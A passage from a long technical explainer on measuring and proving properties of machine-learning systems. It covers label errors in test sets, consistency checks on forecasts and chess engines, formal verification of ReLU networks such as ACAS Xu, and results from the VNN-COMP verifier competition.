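| 30 | 30 | 30 | 94% |

The true accuracy can therefore be anything from 94 to 100 percent. In general, if the measured accuracy is a and the share of wrong labels is e, then

a − e ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |(1 − a) − e|.

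A model with a higher score can be less accurate. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 labels in a test set are wrong. A model that scores 97 percent might be perfect, because the 30 labels it disagrees with could be the wrong ones. A model that scores 99 percent disagrees with only 10 labels, so it must match at least 20 of the wrong ones, and its true accuracy is between 96 and 98 percent.

Developers can narrow the range by rechecking labels, but they have to look at agreements as well as disagreements. Suppose they recheck only the first model's 30 disagreements and find that the label was wrong in 20 of them. Correcting those labels would raise the score to 99 percent. The true accuracy would be 98 percent, because the other 10 wrong labels are on items where the model gave the same wrong answer.

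*TamilEOT* (2026) is a dataset for detecting when a speaker on a Tamil telephone call has finished a turn. Its labels are an estimated 97.1 percent accurate, based on 197 clips that one listener checked, so a model scoring much higher would be repeating labelling errors. The best model scores 86 percent, and label quality does not yet limit it. Label quality does limit scores in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that once systems pass 90 percent, noise in the test labels determines their ranking. Successive corrections of those labels raised the scores of leading language models by ten points.

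### What cleaned test sets show

Researchers often stop using a test once models score about 95 percent, because they assume the remaining errors are the test's fault. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They cleaned samples from fifteen such tests until a perfect score was possible, and called the results platinum benchmarks. To do this, they gave every question to several language models and inspected by hand any that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

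For most of the tests, more than half of the apparent model errors came from bad questions or labels. Without these, the average number of errors per model on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic problems, fell from 18.8 to 4.3. But the leading models of January 2025 also made real mistakes, which a developer who blamed the last few percent of errors on bad labels would have missed. One model divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus, got exactly 737, and rounded up to 738 buses. It made this error 20 percent of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

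Harder tests have more faults. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2,500 difficult questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which cover many subjects, and could confirm only 668 as they stood. It repaired another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the question or answer had been wrong.

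In one study of physics tests, faults in the tests or their grading caused nearly all of a model's apparent errors. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six tests. They attributed 194 to the questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is equal. After corrections, the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47 to 79 percent.

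The size of that rise is somewhat uncertain. On four of the six tests, the physicists checked only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt, so they could not find wrong answers that it had accepted. The two scores for Humanity's Last Exam also come from different sets of questions, because only 116 of the 202 remained after the audit. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the model often solved the excluded questions correctly.

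Scoring programs can contain basic mistakes. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine tests in which a model applies written rules to a case. One program for scoring tax calculations deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejected the answer. Fixing this raised the acceptance rate of three models by more than 80 percentage points on 96 cases, with no change to their answers. In another test, the program that produced the reference answers ignored an instruction to enter zero for a negative amount, which made 27 of the 300 reference answers wrong.

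Some faults cancel each other out. One reference program counted a taxpayer's dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer, which gave the right total of $4,000 in exemptions. Checking the final answer would not reveal these faults, but the program would fail for a taxpayer with two dependents or none.

Cleaning is also hard to finish. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that popular programming test, itself a cleaned version of an earlier one, with SWE-bench Pro. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. Automatic repair can introduce new faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which language models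 rewrote flawed multiple-choice questions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent, but 56 to 68 percent of the rewritten questions had a new flaw.

### When experts disagree

People sometimes disagree about a label even though nobody has made a careless mistake. For example, three of five radiologists might see a tumour in a scan while the other two do not. Developers can handle such disagreements in three ways.

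In adjudication, the experts discuss a case until they agree on one label, or another expert decides. The reviewers in Northcutt and colleagues' study agreed on 77 percent of the ImageNet images and settled the rest together. To repair Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues had two teams propose fixes independently, then had other experts choose between the proposals or combine them. Adjudication works well when discussion brings out something one side had overlooked. If it only ends the argument, the final label hides how close the decision was. Zhai and colleagues avoid this by keeping an "uncertain" category and noting the expertise each item would need.

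**Keeping the distribution.** The label for the scan becomes "60 percent tumour", and a model that outputs probabilities does best if it also outputs 60 percent. A model that has to give a single answer will disagree with some of the experts whatever it answers. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33 percent of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, is irreducible because it reflects variation among the people who labelled the texts. The estimate is less precise when each text has few annotators, and separating real ambiguity from carelessness requires records of who gave which label.

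Scoring a model against a panel of experts means comparing its agreement with them to their agreement with one another. If three of five radiologists see a tumour in a scan and two do not, a model that outputs "tumour" agrees with 60 percent of the panel. Each radiologist in the majority agrees with two of the other four, and each in the minority agrees with one of the other four, so their average agreement is 40 percent. Over many scans, a model that reaches the experts' average is about as close to the panel as a typical member. This measure favours a model that always sides with the majority, even when the minority is right.

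Depending on the case, "correct" means agreeing with the outcome of a procedure, matching the spread of expert opinion, or being hard to tell apart from a competent expert. For the scan, all three stand in for a fact that a biopsy could establish. For the emotion in a text, there may be no further fact to discover. Xiao and Cai use a definition that also covers open cases, in which an output is correct if it belongs to the set of all responses that the rules and the facts support. That set may contain several answers or a request for more information.

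### Checks that need no reference answer

A metamorphic relation is a rule that a known change to the input must change the output in a known way, or leave it as it was. The invariants and k-safety properties described earlier have this form. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state it for any number of inputs:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) must hold.

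A consistency check uses two relations, P and Q. If people can verify that P holds between the inputs, then Q must hold between the right answers, whatever those are. Fluri and colleagues apply such checks to tasks where nobody can supply the right answer, either because the system is better than its judges or because the answer depends on future events.

One of their tests concerns forecasts. It goes as follows, with invented probabilities:

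1. The tester chooses a question, such as whether women will hold more than half of the seats in the US Senate in 2035.
2. The tester writes the opposite question, whether they will hold half of the seats or fewer.
3. The model answers each question several times, and the tester takes the median. Suppose the results are 0.30 and 0.45.
4. The two probabilities should add up to 1, so the size of the violation is |0.30 − (1 − 0.45)| = 0.25.
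5. The tester compares this with a threshold. Fluri and colleagues call a violation strong if it exceeds 0.2.

Nobody knows the right probability, but these two forecasts add up to 0.75 instead of 1, so at least one of them must be off by 0.125 or more. The test does not show which one.

Other relations are invariants. For example, a forecast should not depend on how the tester words the question. Monotonicity requires the output to move in only one direction. The predicted number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest should not fall from one year to the next, and the predicted 100-metre world-record time should not rise. A test covers only the inputs tried, whereas a proof of monotonicity would cover a whole region of them. Fluri and colleagues also checked whether pairs of forecasts obeyed Bayes' rule, P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A). The table gives the share of strong violations.

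| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite questions | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. The figures for Bayes' rule are high partly because Fluri and colleagues take the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 reaches the threshold. The models are from 2023, and the rates are no guide to current ones.

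A model that passes one check may still fail another. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, its rate of strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent on opposite questions but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent on reworded ones. Training or prompting a model to pass a particular check therefore makes that check weaker evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

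Monotonicity also applies to decisions about people. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5 percent, the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. Although lawyers may disagree about who should get bail, hardly any would defend granting it only when the suspect's record is worse.

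### Systems stronger than their judges

Chess programs have long played better than any human. Their results show how strong they are overall, but people can't reliably tell whether a single evaluation of a position is right. But the rules of chess imply some relations that a beginner can check. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. If a player has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.

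Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When they rotated and reflected 200,000 positions without pawns, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it rated Black's chance at zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

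Such failures are rare in random samples, so the method of searching for them matters. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produce the largest inconsistencies, found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling. Letting Leela search eight times as much per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Targeting also mattered in a legal task, where a model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording the fact the model weighted most reversed half of its "no violation" predictions, whereas rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction.

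Research on these checks continues. *JevBench* (2026), for example, applies metamorphic tests to models that make probabilistic decisions.

### Comparing several models

In differential testing, developers give the same input to several models and look for differences in their outputs. If only one answer can be right, any disagreement means at least one model is wrong. Vendrow and colleagues used a version of this to find bad test questions. They expected models to disagree with the reference answer when it was wrong, and with one another when the question was unclear. Their method misses any bad question on which all the models give the reference answer, for example because they all read an ambiguous sentence the same way.

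Disagreement between models also gives a minimum error rate without any labels. Two of D'Amour and colleagues' copies of ResNet-50, described earlier, disagreed on 16 percent of images. Their error rates therefore had to add up to at least 16 percent, so at least one copy was wrong on 8 percent or more. Each was actually wrong on about 24 percent, three times that minimum, because they often made mistakes on the same images. Models that share training data or a design are particularly likely to err on the same inputs, so comparing them will reveal fewer of their errors.

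### Missed errors and false alarms

If a metamorphic relation is valid, a violation proves that there is an error somewhere. As with the invariants described earlier, passing the check does not prove that the outputs are right. For example, a forecaster that always answers "50 percent" would pass the checks for opposite questions, rewording and Bayes' rule.

Xiao and Cai searched a test called PolicyGuardBench for identical inputs with different labels and found 60 groups of them in the strict version of its test set. Any model that always gives the same output for the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels there. This doesn't prove that 61 labels are wrong. Conflicting labels could both be right if the summary that the model receives leaves out a detail that distinguished the original cases.

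False alarms arise when the relation does not quite hold. Two wordings of a question can describe slightly different events, so Fluri and colleagues checked the machine-written rewordings by hand. They also ignored small differences in chess evaluations, because even the best move changes the evaluation a little by reducing uncertainty about the result. A test can also pass because the change never reached the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check that altered the format of multiple-choice questions. For two of the tests, none of the alterations changed the actual prompts, so the model received the same input twice and its answers agreed.

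Searches for faulty test items also produce many false alarms, which made up 49 percent of the flagged items in Northcutt and colleagues' study. More recently, *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* reports that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro identified writing flaws in language-model tests with an F1 score of 0.66, but reached only 0.39 on educational questions. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) Ordinary grading can do worse. Of the 308 answers counted as model errors in the physics audit, 289, or 94 percent, were false alarms. Retraining the model to remove those "errors" would mostly have trained it to give wrong answers.

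## Proving that a property holds for every input in a region

Tests and consistency checks cover only the inputs someone tries. But a trained network is a fixed function built from known arithmetic, so a program called a verifier can sometimes prove that a property holds for every input in a region. The verifier needs a property exact enough to write as a formula, which rules out many of the requirements described so far, but it doesn't need the right answer for each input.

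### Verification queries

A verification query consists of a network f, a precondition that defines the region of inputs, and a postcondition on the outputs. The two conditions take the same form as in the partial specifications described earlier. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output violates the postcondition. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

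The property that researchers check most often is local robustness. Take a point p, such as a particular image, to which the network assigns class k. Let every number in the input change by at most ε, and write fⱼ(x) for the score the network gives to class j. The network is locally robust at p if

|xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every i implies fₖ(x) > fⱼ(x) for every class j other than k.

For images, ε is often as small as 1/255, which is one step on the usual 256-step scale of brightness.

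Monotonicity compares two runs of the network. If two inputs x and x′ differ only in part i, then

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

An "if-then" range property limits the output whenever the inputs lie in given ranges:

lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i implies c ≤ f(x) ≤ d.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of queries from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that covers robustness, monotonicity and range properties. The networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from sensor readings over time. The robustness queries change between 2 and 16 of the readings by 5 to 40 percent, and the monotonicity queries shift readings by 5 to 20 percent. The range properties require the estimate to stay within expected values when the readings do.

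### ACAS Xu

The best-known queries concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The test version has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ and angle θ to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading ψ relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

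Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers for them. The third is that the network should not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In symbols, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v(own) ≥ 980 and v(intruder) ≥ 960,

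then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

A relative heading close to π (about 3.14) means the aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The formula is easy to write because each input, unlike a pixel, is a physical quantity with a known meaning.

Applying four of the properties to all 45 networks and six to one network each gives 186 queries. At first, verifying a single query took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property held in 139 cases and had a counterexample in the other 47. Engineers can now run these checks in commercial software by following MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*.

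### Bounding an output by hand

A tiny network shows how a proof works. Most of the networks in these queries use the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4, and that the property to prove is y ≥ 0. The simplest method works out the smallest and largest value of each quantity in turn.

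| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0.8 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 0.4 + 0 − 1 = −0.6 | 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0 | 0.2 |
| y | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 |

This proves only that y is at least −0.2. The bound is true but too loose, because it combines values that cannot occur together. The first ReLU is 0 only when x₁ is 0.4, and the second reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.8.

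Passing bounds from layer to layer in this way is called bound propagation. The leading tools keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs, which gives tighter bounds. Here the first ReLU never receives a negative number, so it simply equals x₁ − x₂. The second receives a number z between −0.6 and 0.2, and over that range the straight line 0.25z + 0.15 is never below ReLU(z). Substituting the line for the second ReLU gives

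y ≥ (x₁ − x₂) − 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.15 = 0.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 0.1.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0.4, where it equals −0.1. This halves the error but still doesn't prove the property.

The remaining difficulty is that the second ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign. The verifier can split the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, the second ReLU is 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.
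- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, the second ReLU equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, so y = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.2.

The two cases cover the whole region, so y ≥ 0 everywhere in it. Zero is the highest possible lower bound, since y = 0 when both inputs are 0.4.

### Branch and bound

Verifiers automate this procedure, which is known as branch and bound:

1. Search quickly for a counterexample, and stop if there is one.
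2. Compute bounds for the region. If they prove the property, the region needs no more work.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, either by halving the range of an input or by treating an unstable ReLU as positive in one part and zero in the other.
4. Repeat for each part until all of them have a proof, one yields a counterexample, or time runs out.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete, as the example showed. Splitting on the ReLUs makes it complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

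The competition results show how much splitting adds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, in 2026. It looks for counterexamples and then propagates linear bounds, but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while the best tools proved all of them.

Each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, most branches end early because the bounds prove the property before every ReLU is settled.

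### Why exact verification is NP-complete

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this worst case, because Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property made of linear inequalities is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

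A network becomes linear once we fix which of its ReLUs are positive, so linear programming, a standard method, can quickly decide whether a given pattern of positive ReLUs contains a counterexample. The hard part is choosing which patterns to check.

To show that the problem is hard, it is enough to rewrite a known hard problem as a verification query. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "A or B or not C". One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, consists of 3-SAT problems in the form of networks with two outputs. The conversion can work like this:

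- Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The quantity ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause "A or B or not C" is false, and 0 if it is true.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these quantities over all the clauses, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
- A verifier may also try values between 0 and 1. The quantity ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the second output adds up these quantities for all the variables.

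Some input makes the network's first output at least 1 and its second output at most 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, along with thousands of other hard problems that can be converted into 3-SAT.

NP-completeness describes the worst case and doesn't predict how long a particular query will take. The difficulty of a query also depends on how the network is written. The tool ReluSplitter makes a property harder to prove by rewriting the network to have more unstable ReLUs while still computing the same function.

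### Results from the annual competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025 it had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participants had voted for, and 9 extended ones. In July 2026 it had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. The table covers the regular benchmarks and includes all seven tools ranked in 2025 and the 2026 runner-up.

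| Tool | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | Queries solved in 2025 | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Queries solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 95% | 2,344.0 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 2,278.6 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 78% | 1,813.6 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 90% | 1,725.5 | 78% |
| NNV | 796.4 | 41% | 1,149.5 | 59% |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69% | 1,055.5 | 53% |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 59% | 489.3 | 41% |
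| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53% | 450.8 | 17% |

The two years' results aren't directly comparable, because the organisers added benchmarks and moved some harder ones into the regular track. The 95 percent solve rate also may not hold for the queries an engineer might need to solve, because 1,080 of the 2,699 regular queries in 2025 came from a single set of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and the winner solved all of them.

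Across both tracks, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million in VGG-16, an image classifier. A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2025 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about VGG-16, but only 125 of 200 about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Some of the VGG-16 queries allowed only a single pixel to change, while the transformer queries allowed every pixel to change, and their designers had removed the easy ones. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also use operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

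Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this training usually lowers its accuracy. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen contributed image classifiers trained with some of the best methods available. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness.

| Image set and permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
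|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Part of the gap is due to the verifier rather than the network. α,β-CROWN reached no answer within 1,000 seconds on 6.6 percent of the images for the network in the first row, and on 14.3 percent for a wider version of that network.

### Checking the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Running the network on a claimed counterexample easily exposes a wrong one, but a wrong proof is much harder to notice because the competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer. They treat a claimed proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.

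In 2026 the tool ACT returned proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer queries, while the overall winner returned 123. ACT's proofs may all be right, but a false one would probably not have been penalized, because the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the queries for which they could find counterexamples.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers on networks with known errors. It describes how to train networks that are wrong at a few chosen points and reliably right at most others, so that the usual quick searches don't find the errors and a verifier has to attempt a proof. If the verifier claims to have proved a property that has a known counterexample, the verifier has a bug. The first version contained 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

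The 2025 competition included 50 such queries. Every property was false, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. Both tools received credit for these results in the main scoring because it did not use the known answers. In 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on a new version of the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received one, its only penalty in the regular track.

Some disagreements come from rounding. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so even the order of additions can affect a result. In the 32-bit format that many networks use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another.

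On one benchmark of image classifiers, NNV returned proofs for 190 of the 200 queries and α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 queries received both a proof and a counterexample. The main scoring accepted both. When the organisers allowed an error of one millionth in checking the counterexamples, 19 of NNV's proofs were counted as wrong, and its score fell from 1,900 points to −1,140.

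Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for the 2026 competition. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but tools that returned a proof are not penalised. This makes the scoring repeatable, although a borderline case could still give a different result on an aircraft's own computer.

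A stricter approach is to verify the program that will run, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 examples of neural network code in C. The largest network had 170,000 parameters, far fewer than the largest in VNN-COMP.

Another remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a simpler program can check each step, as proof checkers already do for mathematics written by AI. The organisers of VNN-COMP would like to require this eventually. It would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck received no penalties in 2026, but that is weaker evidence of correct results than a proof anyone can check.

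### What a proof establishes

A proof covers only the property in the query. Local robustness compares the network's output at x with its output at p, not with the correct answer, g(p). If a detector misses a No Entry sign in one image, a proof of local robustness at that image guarantees that it also misses the sign in every nearby image. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only correctly classified points, but it depends on the labels.

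Conversely, an accurate network can lack local robustness almost everywhere. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses three classifiers of German traffic signs with accuracies between 82 and 96 percent. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of its 45 robustness queries, and nobody proved robustness for the other two.

Proofs around test images also don't carry over to new images, which will almost always lie outside the small regions checked. Like ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy on a test set is an estimate for future images, and it depends on how developers chose the test set.

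Language raises a different problem because verifiers need a region of numbers, and a set of sentences isn't one. The safeNLP benchmark starts from a sentence, such as one asking a chatbot whether it is human. It adds variants with misspellings, changed words and paraphrases, and uses a language model to convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. The precondition is the smallest box that contains all these embeddings, and the verifier has to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer throughout the box.

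Most points in a box in embedding space may not correspond to any sentence, however, so a counterexample can be a list of numbers that no user could ever produce. In 2026 the two best tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 queries, but these results alone don't show how many of them a real sentence could trigger. A proof is also limited, because the box can miss paraphrases that nobody generated and include sentences with a different meaning. Nor does the proof cover the language model that produces the embeddings.

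For images, a small change to each pixel doesn't resemble most of what goes wrong outdoors. Fog, for example, often makes the dark parts of a scene much brighter. If it replaces 30 percent of each pixel's brightness with a uniform grey of 220 on a scale from 0 to 255, a dark pixel rises from 20 to 80, which is 60 times the change allowed by an ε of 1/255. Raising ε to 60/255 would include the foggy image, but also a vast number of images with random speckles that no camera would record. The query could then fail because of one of those images, even if the network handles fog perfectly.

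### Describing more realistic changes

One option is to define the region by the change itself, such as fog, instead of by pixel values. If p is the clear image and w is uniform grey, fog of strength t gives the image (1 − t)p + tw. Engineers can apply this formula before the network, so that t becomes the input, and let t range from 0 to 0.3. The region then has one dimension instead of thousands and contains only foggy versions of p, under this very simple model of fog.

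Where no such formula exists, a neural network can generate the changes. In a benchmark from the Marabou verifier team, a generator takes a handwritten digit and produces slanted versions of it, and a verifier checks the generator and the classifier as one network. In 2026 six tools settled all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. In another benchmark, the generator produces road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether a second network's estimate stays close to that distance.

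These proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces glare on a wet road, the proof doesn't cover it. Checking whether a generator is realistic raises the grounding problem again. The ranges can also be tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark covers robot camera movement, a realistic source of error, but its examples include a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.

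### From one output to a whole system

The ACAS Xu property above concerns a single advisory, so it doesn't guarantee that two aircraft will stay apart. That depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond to them. Closed-loop verification models this response by combining the network with equations for the physical system, then checks whether any starting state in a region can lead to an unsafe one. A separate annual competition compares tools for this task, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) gives its latest results.

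A shortcut is to find a set of states that the system can never leave. Suppose a function V is at most 0 only for states in this set, and let F(s) be the state that follows s when the network is in control. A verifier then has to prove two things for every state s:

- V(s) ≤ 0 implies that s is safe.
- V(s) ≤ 0 implies V(F(s)) ≤ 0.

If both conditions hold, a system that starts in the set stays safe for as long as F describes it correctly, because the second condition covers one step and applies again after each step. The cersyve benchmark checks conditions of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables, and three tools settled all 12 of its queries in 2026. The equations in F are assumptions about the domain, so a worn brake could invalidate the guarantee even though the proof is still correct.

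Until recently, the competition's file format, VNN-LIB, could not express many of these properties. It could not relate several runs of one network, or two different networks, and it lacked functions such as sine and cosine. People who proposed benchmarks sometimes worked around this by building parts of the property into the network. In a power-grid benchmark, for example, they added layers that calculate how much each output violates the laws of electricity.

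Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the query format on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025. It allows several networks and nonlinear operations, and queries for all the regular 2026 benchmarks were available in the new format. One new extended benchmark checks whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its queries. These counterexamples matter for safety only if the networks' outputs are required to be monotonic.

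A query still doesn't specify a whole system. Daggitt (2026) considers writing the full specification in a general proof assistant, such as Lean, and sending the parts about the network to a verifier. The obvious way of doing this fails in practice because just loading a network with tens of millions of parameters can crash the proof assistant. Daggitt therefore argues for a separate specification language that sits above VNN-LIB.

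Some tools offer a weaker guarantee when a full proof would take too long. NNV and its successor n2v can sample inputs and use conformal prediction, a statistical method described later, to bound the outputs with a stated probability. This works for larger networks, but rare inputs can still violate the bound, and the probability applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the sample.

### The agenda for verified AI

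In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry identify five challenges for a fuller approach to verification and propose a direction for each.

| Challenge | Proposed direction |
|---|---|
| Modelling an environment that nobody fully knows | Learn probabilistic models from data, and record the assumptions so that the system can monitor them in use |
| Writing the specification | Start with the behaviour of the whole system and derive what each component must do |
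| Modelling the learned component | Replace it with a simpler description that is accurate enough for the proof |
| Making the computation feasible | Verify parts separately, and measure how likely or how severe a violation is |
| Building systems that are correct from the start | Use the specification in design and training, with a safe fallback for when assumptions fail |

One proposal is to specify how the whole car must behave, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from obstacles. This rule is easy to state and avoids having to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers can search a model of the whole car for situations where a detection error would break the rule, and then concentrate on those errors. Many detection errors are harmless, such as missing an object far from the road.

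Critics object that the most important properties still can't be written as formulas. The field's own terminology partly supports this objection. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately says that current methods check "properties" rather than "specifications". Most image queries in VNN-COMP concern small changes to pixels because those are easy to formalise, but changing every pixel by 1/255 causes few accidents. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, "do not cause harm" has no agreed formula, even at the level of the whole system.

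The objection is much weaker for systems like ACAS Xu, where the inputs are a few physical quantities and engineers can state which outputs would be dangerous. A proof there can replace more tests than anyone could run, and a counterexample points to a specific fault. When the input comes from a camera, the requirement is easier to state for the whole system, but the proof then relies on a model of how scenes become images, and nobody can prove that this model is complete. For example, engineers can state when the braking aid should warn the crew, but they have to derive how often its sign detector may miss a sign and then estimate the detector's error rate from data.

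## Deriving performance thresholds from a system's safety target

How often a sign detector may miss a sign depends on the harm a missed warning can do. Aviation regulators grade such harm by severity and set a maximum probability for each grade. Pai starts from one of these limits, works out what it requires of the braking aid, and from that derives an allowed miss rate per image. Current aviation guidance on machine learning doesn't explain this derivation.

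### From a missed warning to a missed image

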